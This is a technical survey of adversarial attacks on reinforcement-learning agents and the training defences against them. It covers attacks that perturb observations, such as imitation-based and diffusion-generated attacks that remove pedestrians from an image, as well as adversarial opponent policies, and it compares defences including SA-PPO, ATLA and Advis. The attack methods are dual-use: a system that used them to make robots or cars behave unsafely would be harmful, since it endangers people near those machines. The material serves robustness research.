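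The victims come from safe reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to earn reward while keeping a second total, the safety cost, below a limit. The attacker tries to raise the safety cost and builds three networks to do so:

1. A dynamics model f learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. A surrogate policy π̂ learns the task in the simulator.
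3. A scoring network c learns to give −1 to observations from the recordings and +1 to those the surrogate visits. The surrogate then trains to avoid high scores, and the two take turns.

Nobody tells the scoring network which states are unsafe. Because the recorded controller avoids unsafe states, a high score may mark a state that a safe controller would stay out of. The attacker then uses 25 steps of PGD to

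maximise c( f(o, π̂(o + δ)) ) over perturbations δ within the budget.

The dynamics model receives the clean observation o because the perturbation changes the action but not the robot's true position. The attacker computes everything on its own networks and passes only the final perturbed observation to the victim.

Fan and colleagues tested four simulated car and drone tasks and one driving map, each at three budgets. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at the largest budget.

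| Task | ε | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Episodes of the car and drone tasks last at most 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost. A cost of 256 therefore means the vehicle broke a safety limit in most steps.

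The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those, it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics. It did less harm than random noise on CarRun at the smallest budget and on DroneRun at the two smaller ones, so imitation doesn't always find a useful direction.

The victims' rewards often did not reveal the attacks. On MetaDrive, the car repeatedly broke the speed limit under attack, but its average return stayed between 247 and 256, compared with 256.5 without an attack. Anyone measuring only return would have judged this controller robust.

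Keeping recordings of the deployed controller private may not protect it. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different controller trained for the same task, the median attack did about as much harm as with recordings of the controller being attacked. Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings usually weakened the attack on DroneCircle, but on DroneRun it sometimes made the attack many times stronger.

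They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 under random noise and none of 20 without an attack. The perturbation changed the encoded observation inside the robot's perception software, and they did not try to fool the camera itself. The attacker therefore still needed access to the network's input, though not to the network itself.

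### Misleading one member of a team

An attacker facing a cooperative team also has to choose which agent to mislead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, trained an attacker that picks one agent and a harmful action for it at each step. The attacker has a surrogate model of each team member, trained to imitate that agent's recorded actions. The attacker searches for a small perturbation to the agent's observation that makes the surrogate choose the harmful action, then gives the perturbed observation to the real agent.

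They tested the attack on eight tasks and compared it with several other attacks. For the six tasks that have a winner, the table gives the team's win rate when the attacker acts at every step.

| Task | No attack | One chosen agent | Noise on every agent | One fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% |
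| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Choosing which agent to perturb at each step did much more harm than always perturbing the same one. In the two largest teams, noise on every agent did even more harm. The noise's largest change to any input was about two to three times that of the chosen-agent attack, but the teams were fragile enough that undirected noise eliminated most of their wins.

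This attack is only partly black-box. While training, the attacker controls the environment, can override the chosen agent's actions, and learns from the team's reward over many episodes. An outsider with only recordings could train the surrogates but would have no obvious way to learn which agent to mislead and when.

### Changing what the image shows

A small L∞ budget is meant to keep the perturbed image equivalent to the original, but it also limits the attacker to noise. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a driving simulator. PGD with a budget of 15/255 covers the camera image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians at the crossing in place, while the paper's own attack, SHIFT, can remove them from the image.

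SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing random noise in steps. The attacker trains the model on ordinary play to produce the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker steers each step towards a frame that will make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. This is the critic attack's objective without the norm limit. SHIFT requires the victim's policy, its Q-values and the true frames, so it does not help an attacker who lacks gradients.

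SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history and might delete a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the car might appear to have passed the crossing before reaching it.

The paper tested both against an ordinary DQN agent and five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the agent to resist small perturbations. DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to estimate the true frame from a perturbed one. Without an attack, the ordinary agent scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway. The scores under attack are averages over ten runs with every frame attacked.

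| Victim | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The defences offered almost no protection in Pong but usually preserved part of the score in Freeway. The same diffusion defences had held up well against norm-bounded noise. For example, DP-DQN scored about 29 in Freeway under PGD and PA-AD with a budget of 15/255. A PPO agent protected by DMBP scored 20.8 in Pong under PGD with a budget of 1/255, but −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I.

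This failure differs from the one FGSM exposes. An agent should ignore faint noise in an image, but it should change its action when a pedestrian disappears. Training it to ignore small perturbations can't teach it to recognize that a plausible scene is false. It would need other evidence, such as a second sensor or a reliable memory of earlier frames, but SHIFT-I falsifies the earlier frames too.

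The paper argues that no current attack fully combines three properties that an attacker would want. The image should change in meaning, so that it resembles a different state of the game. It should also plausibly follow from what the agent has already seen and stay close to the true frames.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits what the agent has seen | Stays close to the true frames |
|---|---|---|---|
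| Noise with a small budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

SHIFT-O falls short on the second because objects can vanish abruptly. The paper leaves open whether a future attack could do better. The conflict is probably weaker in simple games. In Pong, for example, moving the ball changes the meaning of the frame but very few pixels. Huang and colleagues had already used an L1 attack to draw a false ball within a norm budget, so the paper's criticism of norms applies best to L∞ noise.

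SHIFT is also slow, taking about 0.2 seconds per frame, ten times as long as PGD. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame at 60 frames per second decides every 0.07 seconds, which is faster than SHIFT can produce a frame, though the paper describes SHIFT as fast enough for real-time use. The attacker also has to train a new diffusion model for each environment. The tested agents acted on single frames, so the results don't cover agents that take stacked frames as input.

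### Reading a robustness figure

A robustness score applies only to the norm, budget and point of access used in the test, so a defence that works at one budget may fail at a slightly larger one. Tekgul and colleagues tested agents trained with the SA-DQN defence at different budgets. In Pong, the agent kept a perfect score of 21 under all five of their attacks at a budget of 0.01, but scored between −14.6 and −21 at 0.02. The Freeway agent lost almost nothing at 0.02 and about a third of its score at 0.05.

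The point of access can matter as much. Tekgul and colleagues also tested a defence that predicts each frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction when it detects an attack. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the defence kept the Pong score at 21 against FGSM, which rewrites stored frames, but the score was 0.4 against the single pattern added to incoming frames. A test with FGSM alone would have missed this weakness, though access may not explain the whole gap because the two perturbations also differ in form.

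No perturbation budget covers an attacker who, as Gleave and colleagues describe, changes what the victim sees only by acting in the same environment.

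## Can training protect a policy from perturbed observations?

Training can protect a policy to a limited extent. Agents that learn to act consistently when their observations are perturbed within a fixed limit keep their full score under attack in some Atari games, and simulated robots trained this way lose less reward than ordinary ones. Several of these defences later failed against stronger attacks, and the most robust agents often perform worse than ordinary agents when nobody attacks them.

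### Training on attacked observations

The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which the agent learns while under attack. Zhang and colleagues tried it in 2020 on three robots trained with PPO, attacking either half or all of the training steps. They measured each agent's clean return (its return without an attack) and its lowest return across five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
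|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 6 → 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | −113 → −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 141 → 113 |

The Hopper agent that was attacked on half its training steps earned a reward of only 174, even when it was tested without attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to unstable training. A likely cause is that an agent, unlike a classifier, collects its own training data. If an attacker keeps knocking a robot over, the robot gathers little experience of walking.

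The training attack was also weak. It searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value, a method that had barely hurt the ordinary Walker2d agent. An agent that learned to resist this attack might still have failed against a stronger one.

Adversarial training did no better on Atari games. A DQN agent trained with attacks on half of its frames scored 10 in Pong without an attack and −21 under a PGD attack.

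This kind of training does not always cause the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues repeated it in 2021, the Hopper agent scored 2,755 and the Walker2d agent 4,058 without an attack. But the training did not protect them. Under the strongest attack, their scores fell to 291 and 733, below the 636 and 1,086 of ordinary PPO agents in the same tests.

### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues proposed training the agent on clean observations and adding a penalty to its loss. The penalty is an estimate of how far an attacker could have moved the policy within the budget at each state the agent visited, and training adjusts the network to reduce that distance.

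For PPO, the penalty is

½ Σ_s max_(ŝ ∈ B(s)) (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where μ is the mean action, C is the covariance matrix of the action noise and B(s) is the set of permitted observations. Each term is the KL divergence that the maximal action difference attack tries to increase, so the agent in effect trains against that attack without ever acting on its perturbations. A coefficient κ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary PPO loss. Zhang and colleagues call the method SA-PPO, after the state-adversarial decision process.

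For a DQN, only a change in the top-ranked action matters, so SA-DQN uses a hinge penalty:

Σ_s max{ max_(ŝ ∈ B(s)) max_(a ≠ a*) [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c }.

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value on the clean observation, and c is a small positive margin. Suppose the clean Q-values are 0.90 for "up" and 0.88 for "down", and the worst perturbation changes them to 0.87 and 0.91. The bracket is then 0.04, and training reduces it. Once "up" leads by at least c under every permitted perturbation, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

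### Certified output bounds

Both penalties contain a maximum over every permitted observation. A gradient search can estimate this maximum but may miss the worst case. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues compute a range that is certain to contain every output the attacker could cause.

The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ from inputs of 0.5 and 0.4 normally outputs 0.6. If the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1, the output must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. The next layer takes that interval as its input, and the process continues up to the Q-values or the mean action. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method, convex relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear unit between simpler functions. The final range includes every output that a perturbation could produce, and usually some that none could, so a penalty computed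 from it is an upper bound on the true penalty.

The same ranges can certify individual actions. If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. For a budget of 1/255, the table shows scores without an attack, scores under ten steps of PGD, and the share of actions certified.

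| Game | Adversarial training | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, output bounds | Certified actions, output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 48% |

An ordinary DQN agent fell from 21 to −21 in Pong under the same attack. For the agent trained with output bounds, the certificate covered every frame of the test games, so no attack within the perturbation budget could have changed its actions or its score of 21 in those games. The guarantee does not extend to larger perturbations, and Tekgul and colleagues' SA-DQN agent lost almost every point in Pong at a budget of 0.02.

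An action can be safe even when the bounds cannot certify it. The SA-DQN agent trained by gradient search also kept its perfect Pong score, although the bounds certified none of its actions.

The robots improved too, though less completely.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO, gradient search | SA-PPO, output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
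| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

A certificate like the one for Pong isn't available here. Almost any perturbation changes a continuous action slightly, and the bounds limit only the size of that change. Certifying the return would also require knowing how the robot's body responds to thousands of slightly different movements.

### Why the theory can't certify a return

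Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty from an inequality that links changes in the policy to lost return. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return without an attack and V*(s) the return under the most damaging perturber. Then, for every state,

V(s) − V*(s) ≤ α · max_s max_(ŝ ∈ B(s)) D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ).

D_TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If there are two actions and an attacker lowers the probability of "up" from 0.60 to 0.55, the distance is 0.05.

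The original constant was α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the proof had dropped a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from its first term. The correct constant is

α = 2R_max / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000, a change of 1%. The size of the constant is a much bigger problem. The agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so it can't lose more than that. A total variation distance of 0.05 gives a bound of 1,000, ten times the largest possible loss. To guarantee that an attacker reduces the return by no more than a tenth of the maximum, a developer would have to keep the distance below 0.0005 in every state.

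One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps in which the attacker can cause a mistake, and the other reflects how long each mistake can keep reducing reward. With γ = 0.99, both are about 100 steps. The bound must hold even for tasks in which every mistake has lasting consequences, but a walking robot can recover from many of its mistakes.

For a DQN, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1, because the agent either keeps its action or changes it. The bound is therefore 0 if no action can ever change, as in the certified Pong games, and 20,000 otherwise.

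The inequality still gives a reason for the penalty, because α does not depend on the policy and training can therefore lower the right-hand side only by making the policy less sensitive to perturbations. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the KL divergence, using the inequality D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). They also replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits. Andam and colleagues state the bound with an average over visited states, which is closer to what the software minimises.

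### A task with no best robust policy

In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist under attack if policies have no memory. Their counterexample is the three-state task described earlier, in which moving earns a point in state 1 and staying earns one in states 2 and 3.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
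|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore the observation, so the attacker can't affect them. Choosing at random is the best of the four from state 1, and always staying is the best from states 2 and 3.

No policy can be best from every state. It would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires it to stay there every time. To earn anything from state 1, it would sometimes have to move when it observes state 1. The attacker could then show it state 1 while it was in state 2 or 3, and it would sometimes move and lose points.

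A developer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most. The example also shows that randomness in a policy can help against an attacker, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic.

### Training on a worst-case loss

Two later methods, RADIAL (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2021) and WocaR-RL (Liang and colleagues, 2022), also avoid collecting attacked episodes, but they take rewards into account.

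RADIAL computes the ordinary PPO loss as if an attacker were present. It uses the lowest probability that the output bounds allow for an action that turned out better than expected, and the highest for one that turned out worse. Suppose the agent chose "up" with a probability of 0.6, and the bounds allow an attacker to move this to anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. If "up" worked better than expected, the loss uses 0.5, so the agent gets full credit only when "up" stays likely under attack.

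RADIAL considers each action separately. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou list this as RADIAL's main limitation in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), because a series of small errors can do more harm than any one of them.

WocaR-RL addresses this by training an extra critic to estimate returns under a continuing attack. After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the critic's target is

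r + γ · min_(â ∈ A(s′)) Q_wc(s′, â),

where A(s′) contains the actions that an attacker could induce in s′, according to the output bounds. The policy then learns to prefer actions whose worst-case value is high. At the fork described earlier, a robot trained on worst-case values would learn to turn right, away from the ledge.

WocaR-RL also includes the SA penalty, with more weight in states where a wrong action would reduce the return most. Andam and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this combination. They derived bounds on the return lost under attack that contain the losses of RADIAL and WocaR-RL. Each bound also has a second term that measures how far the attacker can move the policy, and minimising the loss alone does not control this term.

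### Training against a learned perturber

*Alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA) returns to attacked episodes but uses a stronger attacker. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2021 along with SA-RL, their perturber that learns from the victim's reward. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent's policy stays fixed while the perturber learns to lower its return.
2. The perturber stays fixed while the agent learns from episodes in which it sees only perturbed observations.

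Both use PPO and start untrained, so the agent doesn't face a fully trained attacker at the beginning.

In the second step, the agent never sees the true state, so its problem becomes a *partially observable* decision process, in which the best policy generally needs memory. For example, if a robot's observations showed it upright a moment ago, a new one that shows it lying on the ground is suspect. Zhang and colleagues showed the benefit of memory on their small grid with traps, where a controller with eight internal memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect.

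For the simulated robots, they used an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. They trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives clean returns and the lowest returns under six kinds of attack, including SA-RL but not PA-AD.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
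| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |

ATLA without memory was less robust than SA-PPO on all four robots, although the paper's text claims an advantage on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory improved ATLA on every robot, but an ordinary PPO agent with memory remained fragile, scoring −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant. The full combination was the most robust on every robot.

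Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two weaknesses. A network can react too strongly to small changes in its input, which the SA penalty corrects. A policy can also rely on untrustworthy observations, which ATLA addresses. The first weakness probably matters more for the Ant because it has 111 readings to perturb, and plain ATLA gave the Ant almost no protection.

### A stronger attack on the same agents

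The defences above looked much weaker once Sun and colleagues attacked them with PA-AD, in which a learned director chooses how the victim's action should change and a gradient step finds the perturbation. The ATLA agents in their test had both memory and the SA penalty. On the Ant, with a budget of 0.15, the results were:

| Defence | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
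| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Under the SA-RL attack, an Ant agent trained with SA-PPO had seemed to keep more than half of its return, but under the PA-AD attack its return was negative. An agent trained with ATLA lost 96% of its return under PA-AD. SA-RL had not revealed much of the damage that was possible within the perturbation budget.

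PA-ATLA, Sun and colleagues' own defence, uses the same alternating training as ATLA, but with PA-AD instead of SA-RL as the training opponent. The PA-AD column therefore favours PA-ATLA, whose agents trained against that kind of attack. On Hopper, SA-RL was the most damaging attack on PA-ATLA, reducing its return from 3,449 to 1,529, while PA-AD reduced it to 2,521.

The lowest return under any of the five attacks is a fairer measure, and PA-ATLA still scored highest by it on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, its lowest return was 3,840, compared with 2,576 for ATLA and 2,512 for SA-PPO.

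### How many attackers a test needs

PA-AD revealed weaknesses that earlier tests had missed, but a poorly tuned PA-AD attacker could miss them too. Andam and colleagues examined this in their second paper of September 2026. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD, which differed in settings such as learning rates. For each defence, they picked the most damaging 5% of the settings, about 22.

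Settings that produced a strong attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another. A researcher who tunes an attacker on an older defence and reuses its settings on a new one may therefore conclude that the new agent is robust when the attack was just badly tuned.

Andam and colleagues' remedy was to train 2,328 attackers against every agent they reported:

| Attack | Attackers |
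|---|---|
| PA-AD | 1,296 |
| SA-RL | 600 |
| Robust Sarsa | 432 |

The PA-AD attackers cover the 432 settings with three random seeds each. Earlier studies reportedly used between 30 and about 200 attackers, typically. The larger test takes about 1,382 processor-hours for one agent on one robot, while training the agent takes two or three hours.

They also warn against averaging returns over all attackers. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median returns failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while the agent without such failures ranked lower on both measures. They therefore report the lowest return, or the average return against the small share of attackers that do the most damage.

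Their work also casts doubt on some older results. The original SA-PPO software contained an error in the noise that its gradient search uses to move away from the clean observation, where the gradient is zero. Early in training, when the budget was still small, the noise was too weak and the search hardly moved. Many later methods built on this code and inherited the error. It affects only the gradient search, not the output bounds.

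### Advis

The same paper introduces a defence called Adversarial Importance Sampling, or Advis. It uses data from episodes without attacks to estimate how an agent would have performed under attack. The method uses *importance sampling*, a standard way to evaluate one policy with data from another.

Advis first computes the probability of each recorded action under attack, using RADIAL's rule. It then divides this by the action's probability at the time and multiplies the ratios along the episode:

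ρ = Π_t π_wc(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t).

The worst-case return is the average of ρ times the episode's return. Suppose an episode consisted of two good actions, each with a probability of 0.6, and earned 10 points. If an attacker could lower both probabilities to 0.3, then ρ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The episode would be a quarter as likely under attack, so it would count as 2.5 points in the average. Episodes full of bad actions have a ρ above 1.

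Because the ratios multiply, the estimate captures harm that builds up over many steps, unlike RADIAL's loss. Advis also doesn't need WocaR-RL's extra critic or ATLA's second agent. The estimate is approximate because the worst probabilities for different actions may require different false observations.

The weights can also become useless in long episodes. If every ratio is 0.99, their product after 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the weights over short stretches of each episode and use versions of the estimator that vary less. They also raise the budget gradually until it reaches its full size three quarters of the way through training. The agent can learn either to maximise the estimated worst-case return or to narrow the gap between that return and its clean return. Neither objective was best on every robot.

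### Robustness as a constraint

In all these penalty methods, the developer has to choose how much weight to give robustness. Andam and colleagues' other paper lets the weight adjust during training. Its method, Robustness as a Constraint (RaC), sets the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ η·|J(π_k)|,

where J(π) is the expected return without an attack, J(π_wc) is the return under the worst attack, and π_k is the current policy. The tolerance η is the share of its return that the agent may lose. Training raises the penalty's weight when the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA estimates the loss with the corrected SA bound, and RaC-Radial uses the bound that contains RADIAL's loss.

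The constants in those bounds can be as large as 20,000, so a useful policy would rarely satisfy them. Andam and colleagues therefore replaced the largest possible reward with the largest reward in the current batch of data. They also dropped one term from each bound, capped the penalty's weight and rescaled its effect on the policy.

As a result, the tolerance η does not guarantee a limit on the loss. With a tolerance of 20%, the RaC-SA Hopper agent's score fell 53% under the strongest attacker, from 2,276 to 1,074. A stricter tolerance didn't always help. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 under the Robust Sarsa attack with a tolerance of 20%, but only 888 with a tolerance of 10%.

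### Scores against 2,328 attackers

Both papers use the same attackers and budgets, so their results fit in one table. Each entry gives the clean return and the return under the most damaging attacker.

| Training method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
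| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
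| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on Hopper, RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on Walker2d. Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL improved worst-case return on every robot, as the theory predicts. For WocaR-RL on Walker2d, the penalty raised worst-case return from 185 to 4,444.

Some of the older methods were at a disadvantage because Andam and colleagues tested each technique in isolation. WocaR-RL ran without the SA penalty from its original design, and ATLA ran without either the penalty or the memory that made it the strongest defence in 2021. ATLA's low scores fairly measure alternating training alone, but not the full 2021 method.

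The figures may also overstate how well all the agents perform. Andam and colleagues trained many agents with each method and reported the one that did best against the same attackers, so a typical agent would probably do worse. For each attacker, they also discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes before averaging, so an attacker that made a robot fall in a fifth of its episodes might hardly affect the average.

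On Walker2d, the SA-penalty agent's worst return was 401, far below the Advis agent's 2,155. But when Andam and colleagues averaged the returns under the most damaging attackers, Advis was ahead only if the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer. The SA-penalty agent was ahead when it covered more. Most attackers had therefore missed the SA-penalty agent's weakness, and a test with only 30 attackers could easily have ranked that agent above Advis.

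### What robustness costs

In the table above, the Walker2d agent with the highest clean return, WocaR-RL, also had the lowest return under attack. The most robust Hopper agent, Advis, earned 2,600 without an attack, compared with 3,555 for the agent trained with the SA penalty.

A heavier penalty can greatly reduce the return an agent earns when it is not under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the SA-PPO Hopper agent's return without an attack fell to 1,436 when they raised the penalty weight κ to 1.0, compared with 3,705 in their main test. No value of κ they tested made it as robust as their best ATLA agent. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO earned about half as much as ordinary PPO without an attack.

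Part of this conflict comes from the task itself. If two situations call for different actions but their observations differ by no more than the attack budget, a robust agent can't respond correctly to both. In the three-state example, choosing at random guarantees 50 points under attack but gives up half of the 100 points that an agent relying on its observations earns without an attack.

Another part of the drop in clean return comes from the training method. The SA penalty discourages any change of action, including changes that would not lower the return, and an agent that always took the same action would incur no penalty. Better methods can avoid some of this drop. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial had higher clean and worst-case returns than Advis. On Humanoid, SA-PPO had a clean return of 6,624, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. The Humanoid is hard to train, and a policy that responds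 smoothly to its 376 readings may be easier to learn.

Schott and colleagues designed reward-preserving attacks to reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training. An agent learns little from an attack it can't overcome, such as a strong one in their narrow-bridge example, so they vary the attack's strength from state to state to ensure that the agent can always obtain part of the reward.

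## How does an opponent beat a self-play agent just by acting in the game?

An opponent can beat a self-play agent by moving its own body in ways that lead the agent into bad actions. Gleave and colleagues trained one such opponent to stop a simulated runner, and it won 86% of its games while lying on the ground, without ever touching the runner. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against an opponent that was learning to block it. Training a policy to ignore small perturbations does not guarantee protection against this attack, because an opponent lying on the ground greatly changes what the runner observes, even though the observations are accurate.

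### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a *Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several players. In state s, the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a,b), and each player receives its own reward.

Since the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker can average over the actions the victim might take:

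T_adv(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b).

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The result depends only on the state and the attacker's action, so the attacker faces a single-player problem. The same averaging gives the attacker's reward.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much easier this makes the problem. Suppose the victim always plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Paper then earns the attacker an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per round, while rock loses 0.1 and scissors loses 0.2, so the attacker should play paper every time.

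In the robot games, the attacker doesn't know π, so it can't calculate T_adv even if it knows the physics perfectly. It has to find out which moves work by playing, which is a reinforcement-learning problem. The software for this is short. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated replication of the study, wraps the two-player game in a program that performs three operations at each step:

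1. It asks the victim's network for an action, given the victim's normal observation.
2. It passes the victim's action and the attacker's action to the simulator.
3. It returns only the attacker's next observation and reward.

In three of the four games, the victims have a memory, which complicates the reduction slightly because that memory has to count as part of the state and the attacker can't observe it.

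The attacker needs a great deal of practice against a victim that doesn't change. Gleave and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a self-driving car could buy one and periodically reset it to its factory settings. An attacker could also train a copy of the victim by imitation, practise on the copy and then attack the real agent. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2020), Gleave said that someone who could erase a chess player's memory after every game and keep playing would probably find a way to make that player blunder reliably too.

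### The games and the victims

For *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built the games in the MuJoCo simulator and released the trained agents. Gleave and colleagues attacked these agents instead of training their own, so that nobody could blame the results on poor training.

| Game | What the victim must do | When the adversary wins | Victims |
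|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to a finish line | The runner doesn't reach the line | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball through a goal | The kicker doesn't score, and the goalie stays near the goal | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Outlast another two-legged robot in a ring | The victim falls and the adversary is still standing | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Outlast another four-legged robot in a ring | The victim falls and the adversary is still standing | 4 |

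An adversary controls the part of the victim's observation that contains the adversary's joint positions, which is 24 numbers for the two-legged Humanoid and 15 for the four-legged Ant. Each robot also observes its own joint positions and velocities and the contact forces on its body.

The victims had trained with PPO for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. Early in training, Bansal and colleagues rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking forward, because a robot that can't stand will almost never win by chance. They phased this reward out over the first 10% to 15% of training and replaced it with one given at the end of each game, usually 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss.

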